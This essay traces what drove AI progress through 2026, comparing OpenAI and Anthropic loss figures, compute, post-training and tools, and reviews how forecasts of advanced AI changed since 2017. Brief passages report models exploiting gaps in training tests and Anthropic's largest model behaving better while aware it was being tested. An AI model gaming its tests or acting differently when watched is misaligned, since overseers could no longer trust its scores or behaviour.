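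Anthropic's figures allow a partial check on OpenAI's, because Anthropic measured its models on different text. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026, which it has not released, had a loss of 0.225, so the rate since April was about 0.043 a year. Pretraining at Anthropic therefore seems to have sped up only about twofold. The sevenfold change at OpenAI is probably due to something specific to OpenAI's models or its test.

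The most likely explanation is a backlog of research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had saved up, and then used chips it had bought in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but argues that any more dramatic explanation should have to be more convincing.

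A rough calculation supports gw. Under GPT-3's scaling law, a fall from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest released model, takes about 36 times the compute. Common estimates have effective compute growing about tenfold a year, so two years of ordinary progress arriving at once would be more than enough. OpenAI fitted that law to web text and without a minimum loss, so the 36 could be badly off, but the fall doesn't obviously require anything new. Pachocki gives a similar explanation. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, without separating the two, and less to automation, although AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models.

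### Equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks after Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection is to Pachocki's proposal that companies use it to set common limits on development, but his evidence bears just as much on what caused past progress. He compares each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

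| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's strongest unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

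*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies' losses are on different scales, so only losses from the same company can be compared. The index scores slightly favour Claude because Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's models with publicly available settings.

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while the loss barely changed. The nearly identical losses suggest that OpenAI built both on much the same base model and that reinforcement learning accounts for most of the difference in score. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining but was not trained as a reasoning model, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's Sonnet models also gained about 10 points at constant loss. The newest models also differ in score at nearly the same loss. An unreleased Claude from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238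 and scored 175.8, while Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on what a model can do, but not an upper one.

So no simple rule predicts ability from loss. This is consistent with Pachocki's view, since he had already said that reasoning leaves the loss unchanged. He could argue that GPT-4o's base model already had most of o3's ability and that reinforcement learning only drew it out. Tang and colleagues' experiment on a trillion-parameter model gave this some support, because the number of problems the model could solve at least once soon stopped rising. If Pachocki is right, post-training should eventually stop improving a base model with any given loss, and a better base model should gain more from the same post-training. GPT-4.5 would have been a good test, but OpenAI never released a reasoning version of it.

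Anthropic has published an experiment that is a little closer to the right one, though it measured behaviour rather than skill. According to 机器之心, Anthropic post-trained four Claude models of increasing size in the same batch, then used an automated audit to score how often they misbehaved. The misbehaviour score fell steadily with size, from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence that stronger base models generalise better from what they are taught. The largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may explain its better behaviour.

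### Training runs smaller than outsiders had assumed

On the same day, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and many had used far less. Some of these models were the best in the world when they came out. That threshold is about 300 times GPT-3's training compute, but only a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed a year earlier if OpenAI had kept to its previous scaling pattern.

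Kaplan says algorithmic progress now dominates the growth of capabilities. He thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. If he is right, compute's share of progress in Anthropic's recent models is lower than the estimate of about half in published decompositions.

The disclosure is imprecise because it covers most models but not all, and the founders gave no figure for any single model. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report from a Chinese technology site, adds that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, other companies' models may be larger. Anthropic also has a political reason to stress how little compute most of its models used, since it wants lawmakers to lower the threshold in AI regulation from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

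Developing a model takes more compute than a single training run uses. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The figures are therefore strong evidence against the idea that progress requires ever larger training runs, but much weaker evidence against Sutton's broader claim about computation.

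### How fast Anthropic was improving, and why

The best outside evidence about causes comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

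METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its staff guess that most of it, perhaps 80%, is due to Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work, though they think other causes played a large part in late 2025. The AI mostly assists people and does little research on its own.

Steady growth in compute can explain part of the progress but not the acceleration. If compute supplied half of the earlier progress, in line with published estimates, and its contribution stayed the same while the total rate doubled, its share would fall to a quarter. But the AI assistants also run on many chips, so some of the remaining three quarters depends on computing power that formulas based on training compute do not include.

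The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to describe the record as a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate, though according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at the company's public models could still describe it that way.

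nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a rival explanation that fits the public data well. When the frontier sped up about twofold in 2024, it was really OpenAI's models that had sped up, as reasoning models arrived there first. Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025, when they too sped up about twofold. If AI assistance were behind the second acceleration, one might expect the industry as a whole to have sped up twice, to about four times the original rate. Instead each company seems to have sped up once. So Anthropic may simply have got its boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

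METR concedes part of this in its admission about late 2025. Its staff saw Anthropic's figures for reinforcement learning and still judged AI assistance the larger cause. Their judgment deserves some weight, but readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify and says that publishing the causes would have given other companies a roadmap. Under either explanation, reinforcement learning or AI assistance, bigger pretraining runs were not what changed.

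Google DeepMind, by contrast, said its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate with no significant acceleration, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and more investment by the organisation. This is the clearest recent case of a leading laboratory crediting compute for a jump in capability. But in an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

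The accounts may differ because the laboratories measure different things. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks contain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from Google and OpenAI to argue that real work is messier and that AI's progress on it has been much slower. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew between June and October 2026, but far less than well-known forecasts implied. A company's index could therefore accelerate while its everyday work improves more gradually.

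### Where human knowledge came back in

Companies replaced much of the growth in pretraining with post-training, which takes a great deal of human expertise. For InstructGPT, an early example from 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 people to write good answers to users' requests and to rank the model's attempts. Raters preferred the answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For following instructions, a modest amount of carefully made data helped more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

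Since then companies have turned from general contractors to specialists. For questions with no single right answer, experts write lists of criteria that a grader can apply one at a time. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 medical conversations. Using such a list as a reward in training puts the doctors' judgement into the model almost directly.

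Reinforcement learning also needs an environment for the model to practise in. An environment for programming might contain a copy of a real project with a bug, a description of the problem, and tests that the model can't see. The model edits the code and receives a reward of 1 if the tests pass. Nobody tells the model how to find the bug, just as nobody told AlphaZero how to win at Go. But the rules of Go allow an unlimited number of games, whereas somebody has to choose each programming project and decide what its tests should check. If the tests miss something, a model under strong pressure to score well may learn to exploit the gap. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of these environments, and that Kaplan links some recent misbehaviour by models to faulty environments.

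DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without examples of reasoning, and the model's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek began training the finished model, R1, on several thousand worked examples that its staff had selected and tidied up.

All this counts against claim A. The amount of human knowledge in these systems has grown, mostly in the training data and the reward, two of the five places where it can enter. How much this weakens the claim depends on how widely each piece of knowledge applies. If practice at fixing bugs in one thousand projects makes a model better at fixing bugs everywhere, and perhaps better at mathematics too, the designers have supplied something much more general than a rule about rooks. But if every new profession needs its own thousand environments, progress will depend on experts' time as well as on chips. The companies have not published the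 evidence needed to decide between these, which is how much a model improves on kinds of task that its environments did not cover.

### Marcus on tools

People also write the software around a model. A current AI agent can search the web, run programs, keep notes in files and check a proof in Lean. Gary Marcus argued in 2026 that such tools explain much of the recent gain. When a model answers a difficult sum by writing a short program, the computer running it does the arithmetic exactly, using rules that people wrote. GPT-3 had to do sums inside the network and failed at five digits. If a later model succeeds because it can run programs, the improvement is not evidence that larger networks learn arithmetic.

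Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of progress. The exception was the measure that allows no external tools. Marcus would predict this, so it is some evidence for his view, but one measure out of four could differ for many reasons, and Epoch AI attributes the acceleration in the others to reasoning models.

Tools were available before models could use them well, which is the best argument against crediting tools for the progress. In the spring of 2023, an open-source program called AutoGPT put GPT-4 in a loop with web search, files and the ability to run code. It attracted enormous interest but mostly got stuck. Newer models finish long programming jobs with similar tools, so most of the change must be in the models. OpenAI's experimental model also won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad without tools, and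 OpenAI measures pretraining loss on the network alone, so improvements in that loss don't come from tools either.

A proper test would run an old model and a new one, each with and without the same tools. If tools help the new model far more, the credit can't be divided cleanly between model and tools, just as it can't be between the Transformer and the compute that made it worthwhile. Marcus would still be right that the best systems are hybrids. But a programming language, like tree search in AlphaZero, is a very general hand-built tool. It contains no knowledge of medicine or olympiad geometry, and the model has to determine what to compute.

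## How the evidence changed forecasts of advanced AI

AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 each changed the minds of a few close observers within weeks. Most AI researchers revised their forecasts later, around the time of ChatGPT, and many of the reasons people gave had little to do with scaling curves.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI system might improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Hanson expected AI to need much accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, more than one laboratory could supply. When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky took it as evidence for his own side in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and the program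 had improved. It was also simple enough for one laboratory to build. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being far better than all of them, without any AI redesigning itself.

Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. He also admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, so the result surprised even someone whose position it supported. His point about human knowledge is a little too strong, because AlphaGo Master, which still learned from human games, had already made most of AlphaGo Zero's gain over the version that played Lee Sedol.

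Hanson replied within days that the debate was about one system outpacing everyone else across tasks as varied as those in the world economy. Computer scientists already had simple general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was another. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, where the details matter more than the architecture. He thought AI had advanced slowly when averaged over all fields, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

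Hanson was right that one program can't show how many tools a general system needs, but his reply is weaker against a series of programs. A reader who leaned towards his view said it would change if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. GPT-3 looked a lot like evidence of this kind. In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of the post also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, since a standard design had beaten many specialised ones and then improved substantially just by being made larger.

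### Branwen and Jones on GPT-3

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen admits to having expected the gains from larger models to shrink. Several large models from other laboratories had seemed to show diminishing returns, and Branwen thought that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its performance kept improving along the earlier trend. Its training had cost roughly $5 million, so models with trillions of parameters were affordable. Branwen gave no date for general AI, but noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had extrapolated the price of computing decades earlier and expected the first systems, somewhat below human level, to appear in the 2020s.

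Andy Jones, who later ran the scaling experiments on Hex, made the economic case for larger models that summer. He put GPT-3's cost at $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent around $100 billion a year on research and equipment, so any of them could spend a billion dollars on a model a hundred times larger. Jones called this an overhang, meaning that companies could already build something far more powerful and had not noticed. He found few obstacles that looked decisive. A model a thousand times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, which he thought someone could collect, and running it would cost about $2 per page of output, cheap compared with a human writer. He was less sure that companies could connect hundreds of thousands of chips, and he noted that Kaplan's scaling law might break down well before the money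 ran out.

Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months. Nine months later he called his own post "shrill". The money was available, but persuading the people who controlled it had been much harder than he expected. He had also assumed his own reaction was typical, although he knew nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of GPT-3.

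### Whether MuZero was better evidence than GPT-3

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaZero and MuZero were a better guide to general AI than GPT-3, because they scale with computing power and GPT-3 does not. Branwen took him to mean the computing power used to run a program, not to train it. The game programs play better when they have longer to search, but GPT-3 had no obvious way to use more computing power on a difficult question. Some readers who had expected general AI to come from larger language models changed their minds. One thought reinforcement learning with a learned model of the world was a more likely route, and another thought the excitement about language had delayed progress by a couple of years.

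Branwen disagreed about GPT-3. People kept finding ways to improve its results with extra computation, such as generating many answers and keeping the best, running the programs it wrote to see which worked, or having it write out its reasoning. Larger models would probably benefit more.

EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, appeared the same autumn. In a recorded conversation (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021), Yudkowsky suggested that the result, if true, refuted the view of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to progress fairly smoothly. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, was less impressed. She pointed out that EfficientZero used those two hours to learn how the game works, for instance that touching an enemy is fatal, which a person watching would grasp in about a minute.

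Branwen's expectation has held up best. Today's reasoning models are language models, and they do better when they work longer on a problem. Yudkowsky was right about how much this ability would matter, but developers did not have to abandon text prediction to get it.

### Cotra's estimates

In September 2020, Cotra circulated the most detailed forecast of the period. It concerned transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model, mainly by comparison with the human brain and with the help of scaling laws. Then she projected how much compute the largest training run could use each year, given company budgets, chip prices and better algorithms. Her forecast is the year when the available compute reaches the amount required. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra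 explains that this is the date when such a model becomes affordable to train, which she uses as a stand-in for its arrival date.

Two years later she revised her personal estimates:

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2040 |

She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance. The first was a lower bar. She had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it would soon produce the rest. The second was that such a system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which reduced the computing needed to train it. The continued success of scaling came fifth of seven. She had already assumed an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would work at a large but feasible scale, so two more years of successful scaling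 changed her forecast little. She also corrected an error that had made computing in 2020 look almost ten times too expensive. The revision was not a response to ChatGPT, which came out later, and most of it was not a response to scaling results either.

### Surveys of researchers and a public forecast

Surveys of AI researchers hardly registered GPT-3. The research group AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the first of these surveys, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers answered in 2016. These are the years by which each group, taken together, saw a 50% chance of human-level AI:

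| Survey | When | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* | 2012–13 | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) | Late 2019 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 2060 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by AI Impacts | 2023 | 2047 |

The earliest survey, by Müller and Bostrom, preceded AlphaGo but gave an earlier date than the next three. It also asked different people about a lower bar, AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, so the later dates don't show that AlphaGo discouraged researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* allows a better comparison because it surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again. Their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but so few people answered that the change could be chance. These researchers had seen AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in the meantime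 and had evidently not concluded that general AI was much closer.

Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about full automation of every occupation, the forecast was 2116, 48 years sooner than the year before but 69 years later than the forecast for tasks.

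A public forecast changed faster. In January 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). It requires one system to pass four tests, including a school mathematics exam and Montezuma's Revenge, the video game in which MuZero scored zero. The median forecast was around 2051 early that year, fell to 2032 by August, after GPT-3, and drifted back to 2047 by October 2021. One commenter wondered whether it had moved back because no GPT-4 had appeared, and whether it next fell because of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model Google announced in April 2022. By July 2023 the median was January 2026, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). The Decoder reported that the median for a harder version of the question moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within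 a year, and credited the change mainly to advances in language models.

ChatGPT was a fine-tuned version of a model that OpenAI already had, so much of the change in forecasts after its release came from how many people had now used a language model. One forecaster wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that ChatGPT and similar models had convinced him that a problem he had thought hard was not much of a barrier. He attributed the change to his earlier ignorance, not to major new capabilities in ChatGPT. His own formal model had already predicted human-level language models by 2030, and he thought in hindsight that he should have trusted it more.

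### The update as Bayesian reasoning

Bayes' rule shows how much an unbent curve should change someone's mind. Take two hypotheses. Under *scaling*, a general network keeps improving steadily over several more orders of magnitude. Under *plateau*, the gains stop somewhere fairly soon. Then

odds after = odds before × P(unbent curve | scaling) / P(unbent curve | plateau)

All the numbers in this example are invented. Three people start by giving scaling a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and differ only in where they think a plateau would begin:

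| If there is a plateau, it begins | P(unbent \| scaling) | P(unbent \| plateau) | Odds multiply by | Belief in scaling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably before 100 billion parameters | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| At an unknown size | 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |
| Well beyond GPT-3's size | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |

Branwen, who had expected a bend, was close to the person in the top row. nostalgebraist, who thought GPT-2 had already shown what a large Transformer could do, was closer to the person in the bottom row. Both could reason correctly from the same graph and still disagree about whether GPT-3 was important.

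Evidence for scaling can raise a person's belief in scaling proportionally more than their forecast of advanced AI. Suppose the person in the middle row gives advanced AI by 2040 a 50% chance under scaling and a 10% chance under plateau. Before GPT-3, they give scaling a 20% probability, so their forecast is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. After GPT-3, the probability they give scaling more than doubles to 43%, but their forecast rises by only half, to 0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 10%, or about 27%.

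Cotra did a similar calculation on her real forecasts. Over two years, she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which multiplies the odds by about three. For that change to be justified, everything she had learned and worked out in that time had to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

### Selection, dependence and dates

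We remember AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 because they succeeded. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in the comments under Yudkowsky's 2017 post that laboratories don't report the interesting things that failed. This selection can make a success much weaker evidence for the scaling hypothesis. Suppose an ambitious project has a 50% chance of spectacular success if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If we pick one project in advance and it succeeds, the odds that the hypothesis is true rise by a factor of five. If ten laboratories each try such a project and we hear only about the best result, the chance of at least one success is 99.9% if the hypothesis is true and 65% if it is false, so hearing of a success raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

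However, some of the tests were named in advance. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws four months before GPT-3. In October 2017, the commenter gjm doubted that DeepMind's method would do well at chess, expecting a program like Stockfish to search faster and win. Within two months, DeepMind's AlphaZero paper reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish. As gjm then pointed out, AlphaZero had used far more processing power, so the result on equal hardware was still unknown. The objection is stronger when the games are used as evidence for claim C, because DeepMind chose games that suited its method.

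Checking large sets of questions that people wrote beforehand protects better against selection bias. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* examined 259 AI questions and found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. Forecasters have since done reasonably well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was about right on most benchmarks related to AI research.

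Another objection is that the game series and GPT-3 are not independent evidence, since both came from the same decade of cheaper chips and better methods for training deep networks. If each alone multiplied the odds by three, treating them as independent would multiply the odds by nine and raise a 20% probability to 69%. But if GPT-3 should multiply the odds by only 1.5 for someone who already knows about AlphaZero, the combined factor is 4.5 and the probability rises to 53%.

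The two series come from laboratories with different approaches and provide evidence mainly about different claims, the games about A and GPT-3 about B. Using both therefore involves less double counting than using two language models would. But the difference also limits how far they can support each other. A program's success in learning Go without human games is weak evidence about whether a language model will keep improving at the same rate as it is scaled up.

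A steady fall in loss does not show when any particular ability will arrive. This is the hardest objection to answer, and the forecasters of 2020 mostly knew it. Branwen gave no date, and Cotra needed a separate estimate of how much compute would be enough, which she based on the brain. A loss curve that keeps falling steadily can still make early dates more likely, as in the invented example. Dating an ability can be difficult even after AI has it. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a writer who graded the 32 specific milestones in the 2016 survey calls it hard and subjective to decide when AI first achieved something.

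### How the forecasts of 2020 have fared

Gwern Branwen correctly predicted that larger models would keep gaining new abilities, but misjudged how companies would react. In 2020, Branwen thought an arms race was unlikely. In notes added later to the 2022 follow-up, Branwen says the most important wrong prediction was that the biggest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT was a "Sputnik moment" that panicked them into doing so. The means of progress also changed more than the 2020 essay suggested, since post-training produced most of OpenAI's gains between 2023 and 2025.

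Jones predicted the growth in spending correctly but expected larger models too soon. OpenAI's next roughly hundredfold increase in scale, GPT-4, arrived in March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3. He had also said that progress would probably slow if a model a thousand times larger than GPT-3 was not an obvious challenger to people. But some of the Claude models that led the world in 2026 used less than about 300 times GPT-3's training compute. This was possible because of better training methods, which his estimate had left out.

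Cotra's forecast has been checked the most closely. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that the forecast's premises held up remarkably well but that its date was probably about twenty years too late. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the article, using Epoch AI's figures, puts actual growth at 10.7-fold. Over six years, the higher rate multiplies effective compute by 1.5 million instead of about 2,200. Reaching 1.5 million at Cotra's rate would have taken eleven years.

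Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices. Her main error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year, against roughly 200% in the newer figures. She had relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, lowered its rate somewhat, and warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other. The newer figure is also uncertain, since Whitfill's objection suggests that such estimates could be far too high. If it is roughly right, her forecast took scaling seriously but still put advanced AI too late, because it underestimated how fast methods would improve. That supports shorter timelines, but not the idea that compute explains nearly all AI progress.

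Yudkowsky had criticised Cotra's report because he expected a new paradigm to make her calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, this has not happened, although he was right to expect advanced AI sooner than she did. No laboratory has pulled far ahead of the others either. Kokotajlo judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of its competitors, but in November 2026 the best released models from Anthropic and OpenAI were only three points apart on Anthropic's capability index.

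Hanson's estimate that advanced AI would take centuries looks very poor now that one kind of model writes software, proves theorems and answers medical questions. His view that useful systems would need a lot of complicated detail looks more accurate, if we count the practice environments, expert criteria and tools that companies now put around a network. The researchers surveyed around 2020 could still be right about 2060, because nobody has built a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people.

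### Where forecasts stand in December 2026

The Metaculus date has moved later since 2023. In early 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI was 11 April 2028, according to a copy of the site kept by Longterm Wiki. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published several dated forecasts. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, but nearly all of those who changed their forecasts during 2025 moved them later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier again, which FutureSearch links to rapid progress at Anthropic. FutureSearch also notes that a good Bayesian should not be able to predict the direction of the next update, because anything predictable should already be in the forecast.

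The most careful survey gives much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports answers from April and May by AI experts and by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The milestone is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
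- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panel members forecast the year in which more than half of them would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming that it happens before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the experts' chance by 2050 falls from 50% to about 40%, a rough estimate from multiplying the medians.

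The same panel seems to have underestimated progress on nearer questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one edition of the test soon after the survey closed. In the spring of 2026, the institute also asked for the length of the software tasks, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, and Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. These results suggest that 2050 may be too late, but they concern programming tasks with checkable answers, while the panel's milestone includes every office job.

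The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, is at the early end of the range of forecasts. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so useful for programming that a leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The group now gives the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, whereas it used to rely mainly on how long a task AI can complete. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. That gives a date of spring 2028 if only technical difficulty slows development.

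The forecasts of 2028 and 2050 don't directly contradict each other, because a company could have an automated coder long before a panel agreed that AI outperforms the best lawyers, managers and teachers at an affordable price. The disagreement is about how quickly automated coding would lead to that broader ability. The AI Futures Project expects automated coding to speed up AI research, while the panel's later dates allow two more decades for all the work whose results are harder to check than a program.
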